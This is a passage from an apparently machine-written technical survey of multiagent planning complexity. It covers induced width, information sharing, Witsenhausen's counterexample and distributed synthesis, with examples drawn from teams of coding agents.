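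When a planner eliminates an agent, it records in a table the best value for every combination of the neighbouring agents' policies. It then has to consider those neighbours together, and the extra edges between them represent this dependence.

*Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) works through an example of four agents in a ring, with edges 1–2, 2–4, 4–3 and 3–1.

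| Agent removed | Remaining neighbours | Count | Edge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 2–3 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 | none (1–2 already exists) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | none | 0 | none |

This order has width 2. No other order has a smaller width, because every agent in the ring starts with two neighbours. With 1,000 choices per agent, the first two steps take 10⁹ evaluations each and the remaining steps add comparatively few, so the total is about 2 × 10⁹ instead of 10¹².

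The order affects the width more in some graphs. Dechter gives a six-node graph where one order has width 2 and the reverse order has width 3. In a star with 20 spokes, removing the spokes first gives width 1, while removing the hub first gives width 20. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, but simple rules, such as always removing the node with the fewest remaining neighbours, often do well.

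The star also shows that the number of neighbours doesn't reliably indicate induced width, since its hub has 20 neighbours but its induced width is only 1. In a 10 × 10 grid, no agent has more than four neighbours, but the induced width is 10. Planning for a deployment could therefore take a great deal of computation even if every agent deals with only a few others.

Using a result of Dechter's, Witwicki and Durfee bound the time and memory for optimal planning by

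O(n · |Π|^(ω+1)),

where |Π| is the largest number of policies any agent has, ω is the induced width and n is the number of components. The table below applies this to 12 agents with 1,000 policies each, when every component involves two agents. It takes n as 12, one elimination step per agent. (The all-to-all team has 66 pairs, and counting those instead would change 1.2 to 6.6.)

| Who affects whom | ω | Bound on evaluations | Time at a million evaluations per second |
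|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 12 seconds |
| Ring | 2 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | about 3 hours 20 minutes |
| All-to-all | 11 | 1.2 × 10³⁷ | about 4 × 10²³ years |

Adding one edge to make the chain a ring multiplies the bound by 1,000. More agents add very little computing time as long as the width stays the same. A chain of 24 agents takes about 24 seconds.

In the all-to-all case, the bound is slightly higher than the 10³⁶ joint policies a planner could try one by one. Variable elimination saves nothing there because there is no structure for it to use. The shared spending cap described earlier has this effect, raising the induced width from 1 to 20.

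### Handing out work and merging it

All of this assumes that the graph has an edge between every pair of agents that appear in the same component. A diagram of who affects whom may leave out some of those edges.

Witwicki and Durfee compare two teams, each with four agents and three links. A link means that one agent must complete a task successfully before another can start one of its tasks. In the *fan-out* team, one agent enables tasks for the other three, and in the *fan-in* team, three agents enable tasks for the fourth. If the direction of the links is ignored, both teams have the same star-shaped graph.

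In the fan-out team, each receiving agent's reward depends on its own policy and the first agent's. The components are V₂(π₁, π₂), V₃(π₁, π₃) and V₄(π₁, π₄), so the induced width is 1, and with 1,000 policies per agent, planning takes about three million evaluations. In the fan-in team, the fourth agent's reward depends on its own policy and those of the other three. The single component V₄(π₁, π₂, π₃, π₄) connects every pair of agents, so the induced width is 3 and planning takes about 10¹² evaluations. In general, the induced width ω is at least the size of the largest agent scope minus one.

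An orchestrator usually both splits up tasks and combines the results. When it splits a task among twenty sub-agents and each result earns its own score, it is the hub of a fan-out, with width 1. When it combines twenty results into one product whose quality depends inseparably on all of them, the width is 20. Adding a sub-agent adds one more table in the first case, but in the second it multiplies the computation by the number of policies the new sub-agent has.

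Scopes also include indirect effects. In the model Witwicki and Durfee use, the scope of an agent's reward contains every agent upstream of it, however many steps away. A pipeline of twelve agents may therefore be harder to plan for than the chain in the table, even if it looks the same. If agent 1's mistakes can pass through every stage, the last agent's reward depends on all twelve policies and the width is 11. The width would be 1 if, for example, the twelve agents each wrote a module independently and a separate test checked the compatibility of each adjacent pair.

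The same rule applies to an orchestrator that reads results and then reassigns work. Sub-agent 3's next task depends on what sub-agent 2 reported, so sub-agent 2 is upstream of sub-agent 3 even though the two never interact directly. An orchestrator that assigns all the work at the start avoids this dependence, but it can't adapt to what it learns later, and that ability is often the reason for having an orchestrator.

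### When a merge splits into smaller parts

Some merges that look inseparable can be split into smaller terms. If an orchestrator assembles a report from twenty sections and a grader scores each section separately, the total score is a sum of twenty terms, each involving the orchestrator and one sub-agent, so the width is 1 again. Guestrin and colleagues point out more generally that planning can take less computation when a component breaks down into a sum of functions that each involve fewer agents.

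The interaction graph can still be dense when each term involves only two sub-agents. If the grader also checks every pair of sections for contradictions, the terms together connect every sub-agent to every other.

A merge that needs every part to succeed can sometimes be split too. Suppose the customer pays only if both the web page and the command-line tool work. If the two succeed or fail independently, the probability of payment is a product, p₂(π₁, π₂) · p₃(π₁, π₃). Variable elimination handles products of nonnegative functions as easily as sums, and Dechter uses it to maximise a product when finding the most probable explanation of some evidence. Here agent 2 should just maximise p₂, whatever agent 3 does. But if the page and the tool can inherit the same random mistake from agent 1's interface, their successes are correlated and the product no longer gives the probability of payment.

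Brafman and Domshlak (2008), in *From One to Many*, found a way to split merges in deterministic planning, where the planner knows everything about the starting situation and every action has a predictable result. An action has preconditions, and it can make other conditions true or false. In their running example, a fleet of trucks moves packages, and a truck can load a package only if both are in the same place.

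Suppose truck 1 plans to load a package at time 7, and any of eleven other trucks could bring it there. If truck 1's plan specifies only that some truck must deliver the package before time 7, the planner has to check all eleven potential suppliers together. This means joining them all in the constraint graph, which can raise the width to roughly the number of agents. Brafman and Domshlak's solution is for the plan to specify which truck delivers the package and when, for example truck 4 at time 5. The planner can then check truck 4's plan for the delivery, and check each other truck's plan separately to make sure that truck doesn't take the package away between times 5 and 7. Each check involves only two trucks, and the width can fall to 1.

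The drawback is that each truck has a longer list of possible plans, since a plan now includes a supplier and a time for each condition the truck needs from outside. With twelve trucks that each interact with the others at most twice, there are up to 288 ways to choose the supplier and time for each of these conditions. The tradeoff is usually worthwhile, because most actions in standard planning problems have only a few such conditions.

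For a software team, the equivalent would be an orchestrator whose plan lists the required pieces and names one sub-agent responsible for each. This helps only if someone can check each piece separately. It helps little when a merge keeps the best of twenty drafts, because the value of a good draft then depends on how good the other nineteen are.

### How much agents matter to each other

Induced width records which agents have to be considered together. It leaves out how strongly they affect each other and how much of the world each of them has to think about. Witwicki and Durfee add both to get their full bound:

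O(n · EXP(|Dom(X)|) · (d · |Π|)^ω + n · C).

The symbols n, |Π| and ω mean the same as before, and the rest are new:

- X is an agent's *state factor scope*, the smallest set of facts it needs to model in order to compute its best reply to the others. |Dom(X)| is the number of combinations of values these facts can take, for the agent with the most.
- EXP(|Dom(X)|) is the cost of computing one best reply, which is at worst exponential in |Dom(X)|.
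- d is the *degree of influence*, explained below.
- C is the cost of working out which policies have the same influence.

The term EXP(|Dom(X)|) replaces one factor of |Π| in the simpler bound. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent can solve an ordinary single-agent POMDP instead of trying its own policies one at a time. This is much easier if the agent can ignore most of the state. For instance, the agent that builds the web page has to model the interface but can ignore the state of the command-line tool's files.

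Witwicki and Durfee use this term to explain why an adapted planning algorithm failed. The family of algorithms it came from had handled many agents on problems in which agents affected each other only through rewards. When other researchers adapted one of them to agents that could also change each other's states, it became impractical with just two agents, even when it only looked for approximate solutions. The likelier cause, on their account, is that each agent now had to model much more of the world to compute a best reply. The number of agents can't have been the obstacle, since the original algorithms had handled many more.

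Many of an agent's policies differ only in ways that don't affect the other agents, and the degree of influence, d, takes this into account. In the three-agent example, agent 2 is waiting for agent 1 to finish one task, and what agent 1 does after that doesn't change agent 2's best plan. Witwicki and Durfee call two policies *impact-equivalent* if every other agent's best replies are the same for both. They group each agent's policies into impact-equivalent classes and divide the number of classes by the number of policies. The largest such ratio in the team is d. The coverage-set algorithm in the previous section uses the same idea.

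Suppose each agent's 1,000 policies fall into 10 classes, so d is 0.01. In the fan-out team, a receiving agent then computes 10 best replies instead of 1,000. In the fan-in team, the fourth agent computes 10³ instead of 10⁹. Fan-in now needs 100 times as many best replies as fan-out, down from a million times as many. The shape of the graph therefore matters much less if the agents barely influence each other, and Witwicki and Durfee's measured run times show the same pattern.

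This makes d worth reducing when designing a team. An agent that can affect others only by publishing a file on time has far fewer classes than one that can edit everybody's code. But d is also the hardest of these quantities to determine. A planner can read the width and the state factor scopes from a well-structured problem description, but Witwicki and Durfee know of no type of description that reveals d, which also depends on how the algorithm groups policies. They suggest estimating d by running the algorithm on smaller problems first, which is reasonable for a family of similar problems but less so for a new deployment.

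### Long tasks

The calculations above gave each agent 1,000 policies, which is a small number. In *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games*, Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2011) study teams that make a single decision after each agent has received private information. In one of their examples, two firefighters stand outside a burning house, and each can see a different one of the two neighbouring houses. In such a team, an agent with two actions and ten possible private observations already has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies for that one decision.

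|Π| grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, as the previous section showed. With two actions and two observations, the chain of 12 agents has a bound of about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ at horizon four, 5.5 × 10¹⁹ at horizon five and 10³⁹ at horizon six. The last figure is higher than the bound for the all-to-all team with 1,000 policies per agent. A sparse graph can therefore remove most of the computation that comes from having many agents, but very little of the computation that comes from long tasks. The full bound also grows with |Π|, unless d shrinks just as fast, and an agent's state factor scope may include the history of everything it shares with others, which gets longer with every step.

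Most of this growth comes from private information. Guestrin and colleagues assume that agents can observe every part of the state that matters to them, so the elimination only has to cover the agents' *actions* at each step rather than their whole policies. Their *coordination graph* has an edge between any two agents that must choose actions together. For a ring of 12 agents with ten actions each, the bound is 12 × 10³ = 12,000 evaluations per step, compared with 10¹² joint actions. The same calculation works at every step, however long the task is.

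Sparse interactions are harder to exploit when actions have delayed effects. Guestrin and colleagues test their method on a network of computers where each agent decides whether to reboot its own machine, and a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. A decision affects only nearby machines over one step, but failures can spread through the whole network over many steps, so the true long-term value usually isn't a sum of small components. The method therefore approximates that value with such a sum, with no general guarantee that the approximation is good.

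A communication topology copied from the interaction graph may lack channels that the agents need for planning. In the four-agent ring, agent 4's best action depends on the actions of agents 2 and 3, so after eliminating agent 4 the planner has to consider agents 2 and 3 jointly, although neither affects the other directly. If the agents do this calculation themselves by passing messages, some messages may have to travel between agents that don't directly affect each other. The necessary edges can also change during a run. In *Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin and colleagues, 2002), the coordination structure depends on the current state. For example, two agents that share a test server might need to coordinate only when both have something to test.

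Brafman and Domshlak avoid the problem of long tasks in another way. They divide each agent's actions into *public* ones, which involve conditions that matter to other agents, and *internal* ones, which don't. A truck's individual moves along the road are internal, while loading a package that another truck might also handle is public. Their algorithm first chooses the public actions and puts them in order, then lets each agent fill in its own internal actions. If δ is the number of public actions that the busiest agent needs, in the plan that keeps this number as low as possible, the cost is about

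f(I) · exp(δ) + exp(δω).

Here I is the amount of computation needed to plan for one agent alone, and f accounts for the extra work of fitting that plan around the agent's public actions. Neither the number of agents nor the length of their plans appears in an exponent.

For 12 agents with five kinds of public action each, an agent has 7,020 ways to choose and schedule up to two public actions, whether it makes ten or ten thousand internal moves between them. If it may take up to four, there are about 124 million. So in this setting, long tasks can still be practical to plan, but frequent coordination makes planning much harder. The later journal version, *On the complexity of planning for agent teams and its implications* (2013), also applies this idea to single-agent problems, some of which become easier when treated as problems for a team.

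This may not carry over well to coding agents. An agent might make hundreds of edits in its own branch and merge only twice, which looks like a small δ. But its edits don't have predictable results, and it may learn something halfway through that changes what the others should do. Brafman and Domshlak's model leaves out both possibilities.

When agents do have private information and the task is long, planners usually give up the guarantee of an optimal plan. Kumar and Zilberstein's constraint-based dynamic programming (2009) applies to networks of agents that affect each other only through rewards. It works backwards from the last step and keeps a limited number of candidate policies per agent, so it may discard the best ones. Its running time grows linearly with the horizon. The time for each step is exponential only in a number that depends on how the agents interact, and limiting the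 candidate policies keeps the base of that exponential small.

Oliehoek and colleagues similarly give up guaranteed optimality to reduce computation. They prove that exact elimination still takes time exponential in the number of possible private observations, even when the graph is sparse and each agent acts only once. They instead use *max-plus*, in which neighbouring parts of the graph repeatedly exchange estimates of how good each choice would be. Each round takes little computation if few agents share a component, but on graphs with loops the estimates may never settle on the best joint policy.

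## How the sharing of information among agents changes what can be computed

The tiling problem is hard because neither agent knows which square the other has seen. Much of the difficulty of planning for a team comes from agents having to guess what the others have seen. The *information structure* of a team specifies who knows what, and when. Changing it can move a planning problem into a much easier complexity class even if the interaction graph stays the same.

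### When agents can tell each other everything

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) adds messages to the Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives its observation, sends a message, reads the others' messages and then acts. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, the agents remember everything, and sending a message may reduce the team's reward.

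Pynadath and Tambe prove that agents can't do better than report everything they observe if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward and a message can contain a whole observation. An agent that has all the observations can work out what the team would have done with less information, and do its part of that if nothing better is available.

All the agents then have the same history, so the team is equivalent to a single agent with partial observations, which receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's actions. The table gives the complexity of planning over a finite horizon, and each problem is complete for the class shown.

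| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages at any price | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P | P |
| Their pooled observations reveal the full state (Dec-MDP) | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Part of the state may stay hidden from all of them (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| They observe nothing | NP | NP | NP |

The NEXP entries in the middle column cover every possible penalty for sending messages, but the hardness proof uses teams that can't send messages at all. The proof therefore doesn't show that planning is equally hard when the penalty is small.

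Lowering a planning problem's complexity can leave the team worse off. Removing every sensor from a Dec-POMDP lowers the complexity from NEXP to NP, but the agents then have to follow a fixed sequence of actions and will usually get less reward.

Even a problem in P can take an impractical amount of computation, because the input includes transition probabilities for every joint action, and twenty agents with ten actions each have 10²⁰ joint actions. If the interaction graph is sparse, planners can use Guestrin and colleagues' coordination graphs to avoid enumerating them all.

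Language-model agents that share everything can accumulate more text than many models can hold. If twenty agents each produce 2,000 tokens per step and all of them read everything, each would have to read about two million tokens over fifty steps. Many models would have to drop or summarise older text long before reaching that total, so the assumption that agents remember everything would fail.

### Actions that double as messages

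Agents can also inform each other through what they do, and this can make even very simple problems hard. A standard easy case in control theory has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. If one controller has all the available information, its best policy is linear. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed that the best policy may not be linear when two controllers have different information.

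In his example, the state starts at a random number X₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 sees X₀ exactly and adds U₁, which changes the state to X₁ = X₀ + U₁. Controller 2 sees only Y = X₁ + N, where N is noise with standard deviation 1, and subtracts U₂. Together they try to minimise

k² · E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²].

Controller 1 therefore has perfect information but pays for each move, while controller 2 moves for free but sees a blurred state.

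In the usual test case, σ = 5 and k = 0.2, and the best pair of linear policies has a total cost of about 0.96. In Witsenhausen's alternative, controller 1 moves the state to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative, in effect using the state to send controller 2 a one-bit message. Controller 2 only has to tell +5 from −5, which the noise almost never makes difficult. The total cost is about 0.40, nearly all of it from controller 1's moves.

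Something similar could happen in the coding team if agent 1 knows what the customer wants but can't message agent 2. Agent 1 might choose clumsy function names that reveal the customer's wishes. The best name depends on how agent 2 will interpret it, and agent 2's best interpretation depends on how agent 1 chooses names, so a planner has to search over ways of naming and ways of interpreting together.

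Nobody found an exact solution to Witsenhausen's problem for decades, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that a discrete version is NP-complete. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) claim that linear policies are always optimal if σ is at most ½, and that for larger σ they are optimal exactly when k, which sets the penalty for moving, is large enough. At σ = 5, their formula requires k to be at least about 1.98, roughly ten times the value in the test case.

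Lu and Li claim that, below that boundary, no exactly optimal policy for controller 1 belongs to a very broad class of functions, which includes every function a finite formula can build from polynomials and exponentials. The proof appeared this month, so other researchers have had little time to check it. The numerical tests are consistent with it so far. Lu and Li searched directly at 192 combinations of k and σ and found a nonlinear policy that beat the best linear one at 39 of them, all on the predicted side of the boundary.

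Good policies need not be hard to find, though. As Lu and Li note, Grover, Park and Sahai had already shown that fairly simple strategies come within a constant factor of the optimal cost for all values of k and σ.

Whether a direct channel between the controllers makes signalling unnecessary seems to depend a good deal on whether communication is perfect. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) cites a proof that linear policies are optimal again if the channel is extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity. But Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that adding a channel doesn't in itself remove the core difficulty.

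### Knowing what an earlier agent knew

In 1972, Ho and Chu found that agents have no reason to signal if, whenever one agent's action affects what another observes, the second also knows everything the first knew when it acted. Control theorists call such an information structure *partially nested*. Witsenhausen's example violates this condition because controller 1's action affects what controller 2 observes, but controller 2 doesn't know X₀.

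If the condition holds, the affected agent can work out what the earlier agent did from that agent's policy and information, and can correct its own observations accordingly. The earlier agent has nothing to gain from hiding a message in its action, since the other already has the information. Ho and Chu proved that linear policies are then optimal for teams with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. (Strictly, the policies may also include a constant term.)

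For the coding team, the condition would require agent 2 to have access to whatever agent 1 had read before writing the interface, including any conversation with the customer. Access to the finished interface wouldn't be enough.

Ho and Chu's result doesn't make planning easy in general, though. The Dec-POMDP version of the tiling problem meets their condition: each agent names a tile at the end, and neither agent's answer affects what the other observes, so neither has to pass on what it knew. Planning is still NEXP-complete. Partial nesting removes the incentive to signal, but agents may still have to guess what others have seen, which is easy to handle only in special cases such as the linear one.

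### Planning from common knowledge

Many teams share only some of their information. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a method for using the shared part. In the model, each agent has a current observation, a private memory and access to a shared memory. After acting, the agent copies some of its private information to the shared memory according to a fixed protocol. Nothing is ever deleted from the shared memory.

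In a small example with a single decision, two agents both see one bit, each also sees a private bit, and each then chooses between two actions. An agent's policy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of the two bits it sees, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies and the team has 16² = 256 joint policies.

Now suppose a *coordinator* sees only the shared bit. It doesn't know the agents' private bits, so it gives each agent a *prescription* rather than an action. A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to each value of the private bit. Each agent has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. The coordinator can find the best pair for each value of the shared bit separately, so it compares 16 + 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256.

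For longer tasks, the method works as follows:

1. Introduce a coordinator that sees the shared memory and nothing else. At each step it gives every agent a prescription, which maps that agent's private information to an action.
2. Treat the coordinator as a single agent in a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the environment's state and everybody's private information. The coordinator's actions are the prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the agents add to the shared memory.
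3. Solve this POMDP with standard methods. The coordinator's belief assigns a probability to each combination of environment state and private information, and the best prescriptions depend only on this belief.
4. Remove the coordinator. Every agent can see the shared memory, so each can compute the belief for itself, look up its own prescription and apply it to its private information.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that this gives an optimal joint policy for the original team. The coordinator is only a planning device, not an orchestrator. It has less information than any of the agents, and nobody has to build it.

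The method also avoids a problem with improving one agent's policy at a time. If agent 2's policy depends on every detail of the shared history, agent 1 may need all those details to predict agent 2. Neither can simplify its policy alone. The coordinator changes both policies together, so both agents can replace the shared history with the belief.

How much this saves depends on how much stays private. Suppose two agents have two actions and two possible observations each, and everything they see and do becomes common knowledge after a fixed delay. An agent's private information then consists of its most recent observations. (The prescriptions already determine its recent actions.)

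| Delay in steps | Private histories per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Pairs of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

These numbers don't grow with the horizon. With a delay of one step, the coordinator has 16 choices per step whether the task lasts five steps or fifty. If the agents share nothing, their private histories keep getting longer and the doubly exponential growth returns. For a team of coding agents, frequent updates to a shared log might therefore simplify planning more than a few long reports would. But the coordinator must still solve a POMDP, which can be very hard.

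The overview *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists several earlier methods that used the same idea for particular cases, such as periodic sharing and delayed sharing of the state. It adds that the approach works for a more general class of models than the one above.

### Sharing in one direction, after a delay, or by chance

Even with a coordinator, choosing all the agents' prescriptions together can take a huge amount of computation. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez et al., 2024) shows how to choose them one agent at a time without giving up optimality. The method requires *hierarchical* sharing, meaning the agents can be ranked so that each one knows everything that those below it have observed and done.

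A system whose orchestrator reads every sub-agent's transcript doesn't satisfy this condition if two of the sub-agents can't see each other's work. The orchestrator knows more than either of them, but neither sub-agent knows everything the other does. A chain of reviewers would satisfy it if each reviewer could read everything the previous one could.

Liu and Zhang's *Partially Observable Multi-agent RL with (Quasi-)Efficiency* (2023) studies agents that may have different rewards and may have to learn how their environment works. It gives algorithms that find an approximate equilibrium in *quasi-polynomial* time, something like n^(log n) steps. This is far less than exponential time but can still be impractical, since n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000.

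Liu and Zhang's result requires the agents' joint observations to be informative enough that different beliefs about the state predict noticeably different observations. This lets a planner ignore old observations with little loss. The agents must also share enough information, for example with a one-step delay, that the beliefs they derive from it don't depend on which policies they have been following. Liu and Zhang prove hardness results showing why the result needs both informative observations and information sharing. Finding the best joint policy for a team with a common reward takes further assumptions about the structure of the problem.

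In practice, agents may not know when they will next be able to communicate. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models this with a random waiting time for each agent, which can depend on the state and the agents' actions. When the waiting time reaches zero, the agent adds its history to a shared blackboard and reads what the other connected agents have posted. Until then, it relies on its own memory. The model includes constant sharing and no sharing as special cases, so planning remains NEXP-complete in the worst case.

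Al-Husseini and colleagues computed the value of the best joint policy for several small test problems. Higher numbers are better.

| Problem | Horizon | No sharing | Occasional sharing | Constant sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rovers, beacons at survey sites | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
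| Mars rovers, beacons at drill sites | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Evacuation of patients by sea and air | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In the Mars problem, the benefit of sharing information depends on where agents can communicate. Beacons at the drill sites bring almost the full benefit of constant sharing, while beacons at the survey sites bring none. Occasional sharing can also take more computation to plan for than no sharing or constant sharing. With beacons at the survey sites, the planner needed 143 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for no sharing and 3 for constant sharing. In the evacuation problem at horizon eight, the planner ran out of memory with occasional sharing.

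### Building agents from a specification

The results so far concern joint policies with a high average reward. *Distributed synthesis* instead automatically constructs agents that satisfy a specification on every possible run, whatever the environment does. A specification might require that every request eventually gets a reply. The designer supplies the specification and an *architecture*, a diagram of which variables each agent reads and writes. The runs never end, and the agents may use any finite amount of memory.

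Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, proved that this problem is undecidable for an architecture with just two agents:

```
                +--- x ---> agent 1 ---> a
environment ----|
                +--- y ---> agent 2 ---> b
```

The proof resembles the tiling argument on a board with no edges. Agent 1 reads only x and agent 2 reads only y. The specification requires each agent to write out the successive steps of a computer program after the agent receives a signal on its input. The environment can send the two signals at different times, and the specification compares the agents' outputs. Because neither agent knows when the other started, both can pass every comparison only by writing out the true computation. If the specification also requires the computation to finish, suitable agents exist exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm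 can decide halting for every program.

The same problem is decidable for a pipeline:

```
environment --- x ---> agent 1 --- m ---> agent 2 ---> b
```

Here agent 2 sees only the message m. Agent 1 wrote that message, so it always knows at least as much as agent 2.

Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005), in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, showed that synthesis is decidable for an architecture exactly when it has no *information fork*. An architecture has an information fork if the environment can send each of two agents information that the other can't see. Without a fork, the agents can be ranked by how much they know, much as in hierarchical sharing, and an algorithm can handle them in that order.

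Adding a message channel between the two agents in the first diagram doesn't remove the fork, because a specification could require the channel to stay silent. Letting agent 1 read y as well as x does remove it. The sharing has to be complete, but only in one direction. The coding team would have a fork if only agent 2 could read the browser's error log and only agent 3 could read the terminal's. Letting agent 3 read both logs would remove that fork, though the team might have others.

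Decidable problems of this kind can still be impractical to solve. For pipelines, the worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of agents. Undecidability depends on the agents having unlimited memory. If the designer limits the number of internal states, there are only finitely many candidate solutions, and a model checker can test each one.

### How much communication is worth its cost

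If messages are expensive, agents have to decide which ones to send. STEAM, a teamwork algorithm that Tambe published in 1997, uses a simple rule for telling teammates that a shared goal has been reached. An agent sends the message if

τ · C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, C_mt is the cost of their carrying on regardless, and C_c is the cost of the message. If there is a 10% chance that agent 2 hasn't noticed the finished interface, and the wasted work would cost 20 points, a message that costs one point is worth sending.

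Pynadath and Tambe compared this rule with an exact calculation of whether sending the message at that moment increases the team's expected reward. They found that STEAM tends to send too many messages in a significant range of problems. But the exact calculation covers all possible sequences of states and observations, so its running time grows exponentially with the horizon. A rough rule that wastes some messages may therefore be more practical.

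Deciding whether to communicate is easier if agents rarely affect each other. *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs* (Melo, Spaan and Witwicki, 2012) studies two robots that start on opposite sides of a narrow doorway and have to reach goals on the other side. They get in each other's way only in the doorway, where a collision brings a large penalty. Robot 1 can't see robot 2 but can ask for its position.

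Robot 1 asked questions everywhere along its route when there was no penalty for asking, but only near the doorway on its own side when each question carried a penalty of 0.3 points. In the version where the robots' movements sometimes failed, the reported frequencies add up to about 7.7 questions per run without the penalty and about 1.3 with it.

Melo and colleagues also use the sparse interactions to simplify planning. Each robot assumes that the other behaves as it would if both could see everything, and then solves a single-agent POMDP in which asking a question is one of the actions. This avoids searching over joint policies but doesn't guarantee an optimal result. The assumption is reasonable while the robots are far apart, since each would head for its goal anyway. It becomes less reliable if they affect each other often, because each robot's behaviour then depends more on what it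 knows about the other.

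## Experiments with planning and learning algorithms that use sparse interactions

The bounds in the last three sections are for the worst case, so they don't show how long an algorithm takes on an ordinary problem. Witwicki and Durfee tested whether their bound, which combines induced width with the degree of influence, could still predict which problems take longer. They ran Optimal Influence-Space search (OIS), which always finds an optimal joint policy, on random problems for the four-agent fan-out team (one agent enables tasks for three others) and fan-in team (three agents enable tasks for a fourth).

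Each agent had three tasks with random durations and values, and had to start and finish each task within a set time window. Witwicki and Durfee varied the length of the windows from one step to five and generated 20 random problems for each length and team. The windows matter because an agent in this model affects its neighbours only through whether and when it completes a task they are waiting for. A short window leaves few possible finishing times, so most of the agent's policies have the same effect on the other agents.

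The test had three steps:

1. Witwicki and Durfee solved smaller problems with two agents. They recorded m, the average number of distinct influences one agent could have on another, and t, the average time needed to compute one best reply.
2. They put these measurements into the bound, which gives a predicted time of about 4 · t · m^ω for four agents. The induced width ω is 1 for fan-out and 3 for fan-in.
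3. They ran OIS on the four-agent problems and compared the average times with the predictions.

For example, if m is 3 for both teams, the formula predicts that fan-in takes 9 times as long as fan-out, and if m is 300, 90,000 times as long. The measured times followed this pattern. With short windows, the shape of the graph made little difference. As the windows got longer, m grew exponentially and fan-in became far slower than fan-out.

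The predictions were too high for both teams. One reason is that the formula assumes all four agents must compute best replies, but in fan-in only the fourth agent does. Best replies also took less time than in the worst case, since t grew roughly in proportion to the number of states instead of exponentially.

This is good evidence that width and influence together predict average planning time better than either does alone. It doesn't show that anyone could predict planning time for a new kind of problem, because Witwicki and Durfee measured m and t on problems from the same family. Even within that family, m varied widely between problems with equally long windows. A further test suggested that m also depends on when the window opens.

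### Planning against a summary of the neighbours

OIS saves time through *influence-based abstraction*, in which an agent plans using only a summary of how its neighbours affect it. Suppose agent 1 in the coding team publishes its interface at step 3 with probability ½, and otherwise at step 5. To plan the web page, agent 2 needs only the probability that the interface appears at each step if it hasn't appeared before. That probability is ½ at step 3, 0 at step 4 and 1 at step 5. Agent 1 may have thousands of policies that produce these three probabilities, and agent 2 can treat them all alike.

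Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki (2015), in *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning*, extend this idea to groups of agents. A group's local model has the transition probabilities

P(x′ | x, D, a) = Σ_u P(x′ | x, a, u) · I(u | D).

Here x and x′ are the group's current and next local states, a is its joint action, and u stands for the actions and events outside the group that directly affect x′. The summary I(u | D) gives the probability of each u given D, the part of the group's history that helps to predict u. In the example, D records that the interface was still missing at step 4, so agent 2 is certain that it will arrive at step 5.

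Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a best response to this summary earns exactly as much as a best response to the outsiders' complete policies. The summary is hard to compute, because working out I(u | D) requires a calculation about the rest of the system. D may also have to include a long history, which makes the local model large.

An algorithm can therefore search over combinations of influences instead of combinations of policies. A*-OIS, a later version of OIS, discards a partial combination if even an optimistic estimate of its value is too low. With a simple estimate, A*-OIS examined 2,072 nodes of the search tree in 1,179 seconds on the HouseSearch test problem with a diamond-shaped layout and a horizon of four. Tighter limits on how much help an agent could expect from others reduced this to 183 nodes and 64 seconds. When the estimate also accounted for agents seeing only part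 of the state, the search examined 119 nodes in 40 seconds.

A more careful estimate can take more computing time than it saves. In a HouseSearch layout made of squares, accounting for partial observation reduced the number of nodes from 816 to 752 but raised the time from 3,924 to 6,760 seconds.

### Agents that share only a reward

*Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)* (Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues, 2015) studies contractors who maintain a road network. Each contractor has its own list of jobs and does each job once, with a known probability of finishing late. If several contractors work on nearby roads at the same time, traffic suffers and the group pays a fine. The contractors affect each other only through these fines, so the problem is transition-independent. Unlike agents in a Dec-POMDP, they all see the full state, including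 each other's delays.

Seeing everything makes the sparse structure harder to use. A contractor who sees a delay across the city may change its plans because the contractors in between will react to that delay. The value of the best joint policy therefore doesn't split into local terms. But after a run has ended, its total reward is a plain sum of costs and fines that each involve only a few agents. The algorithm of Scharpff and colleagues, called CoRe, uses this fact:

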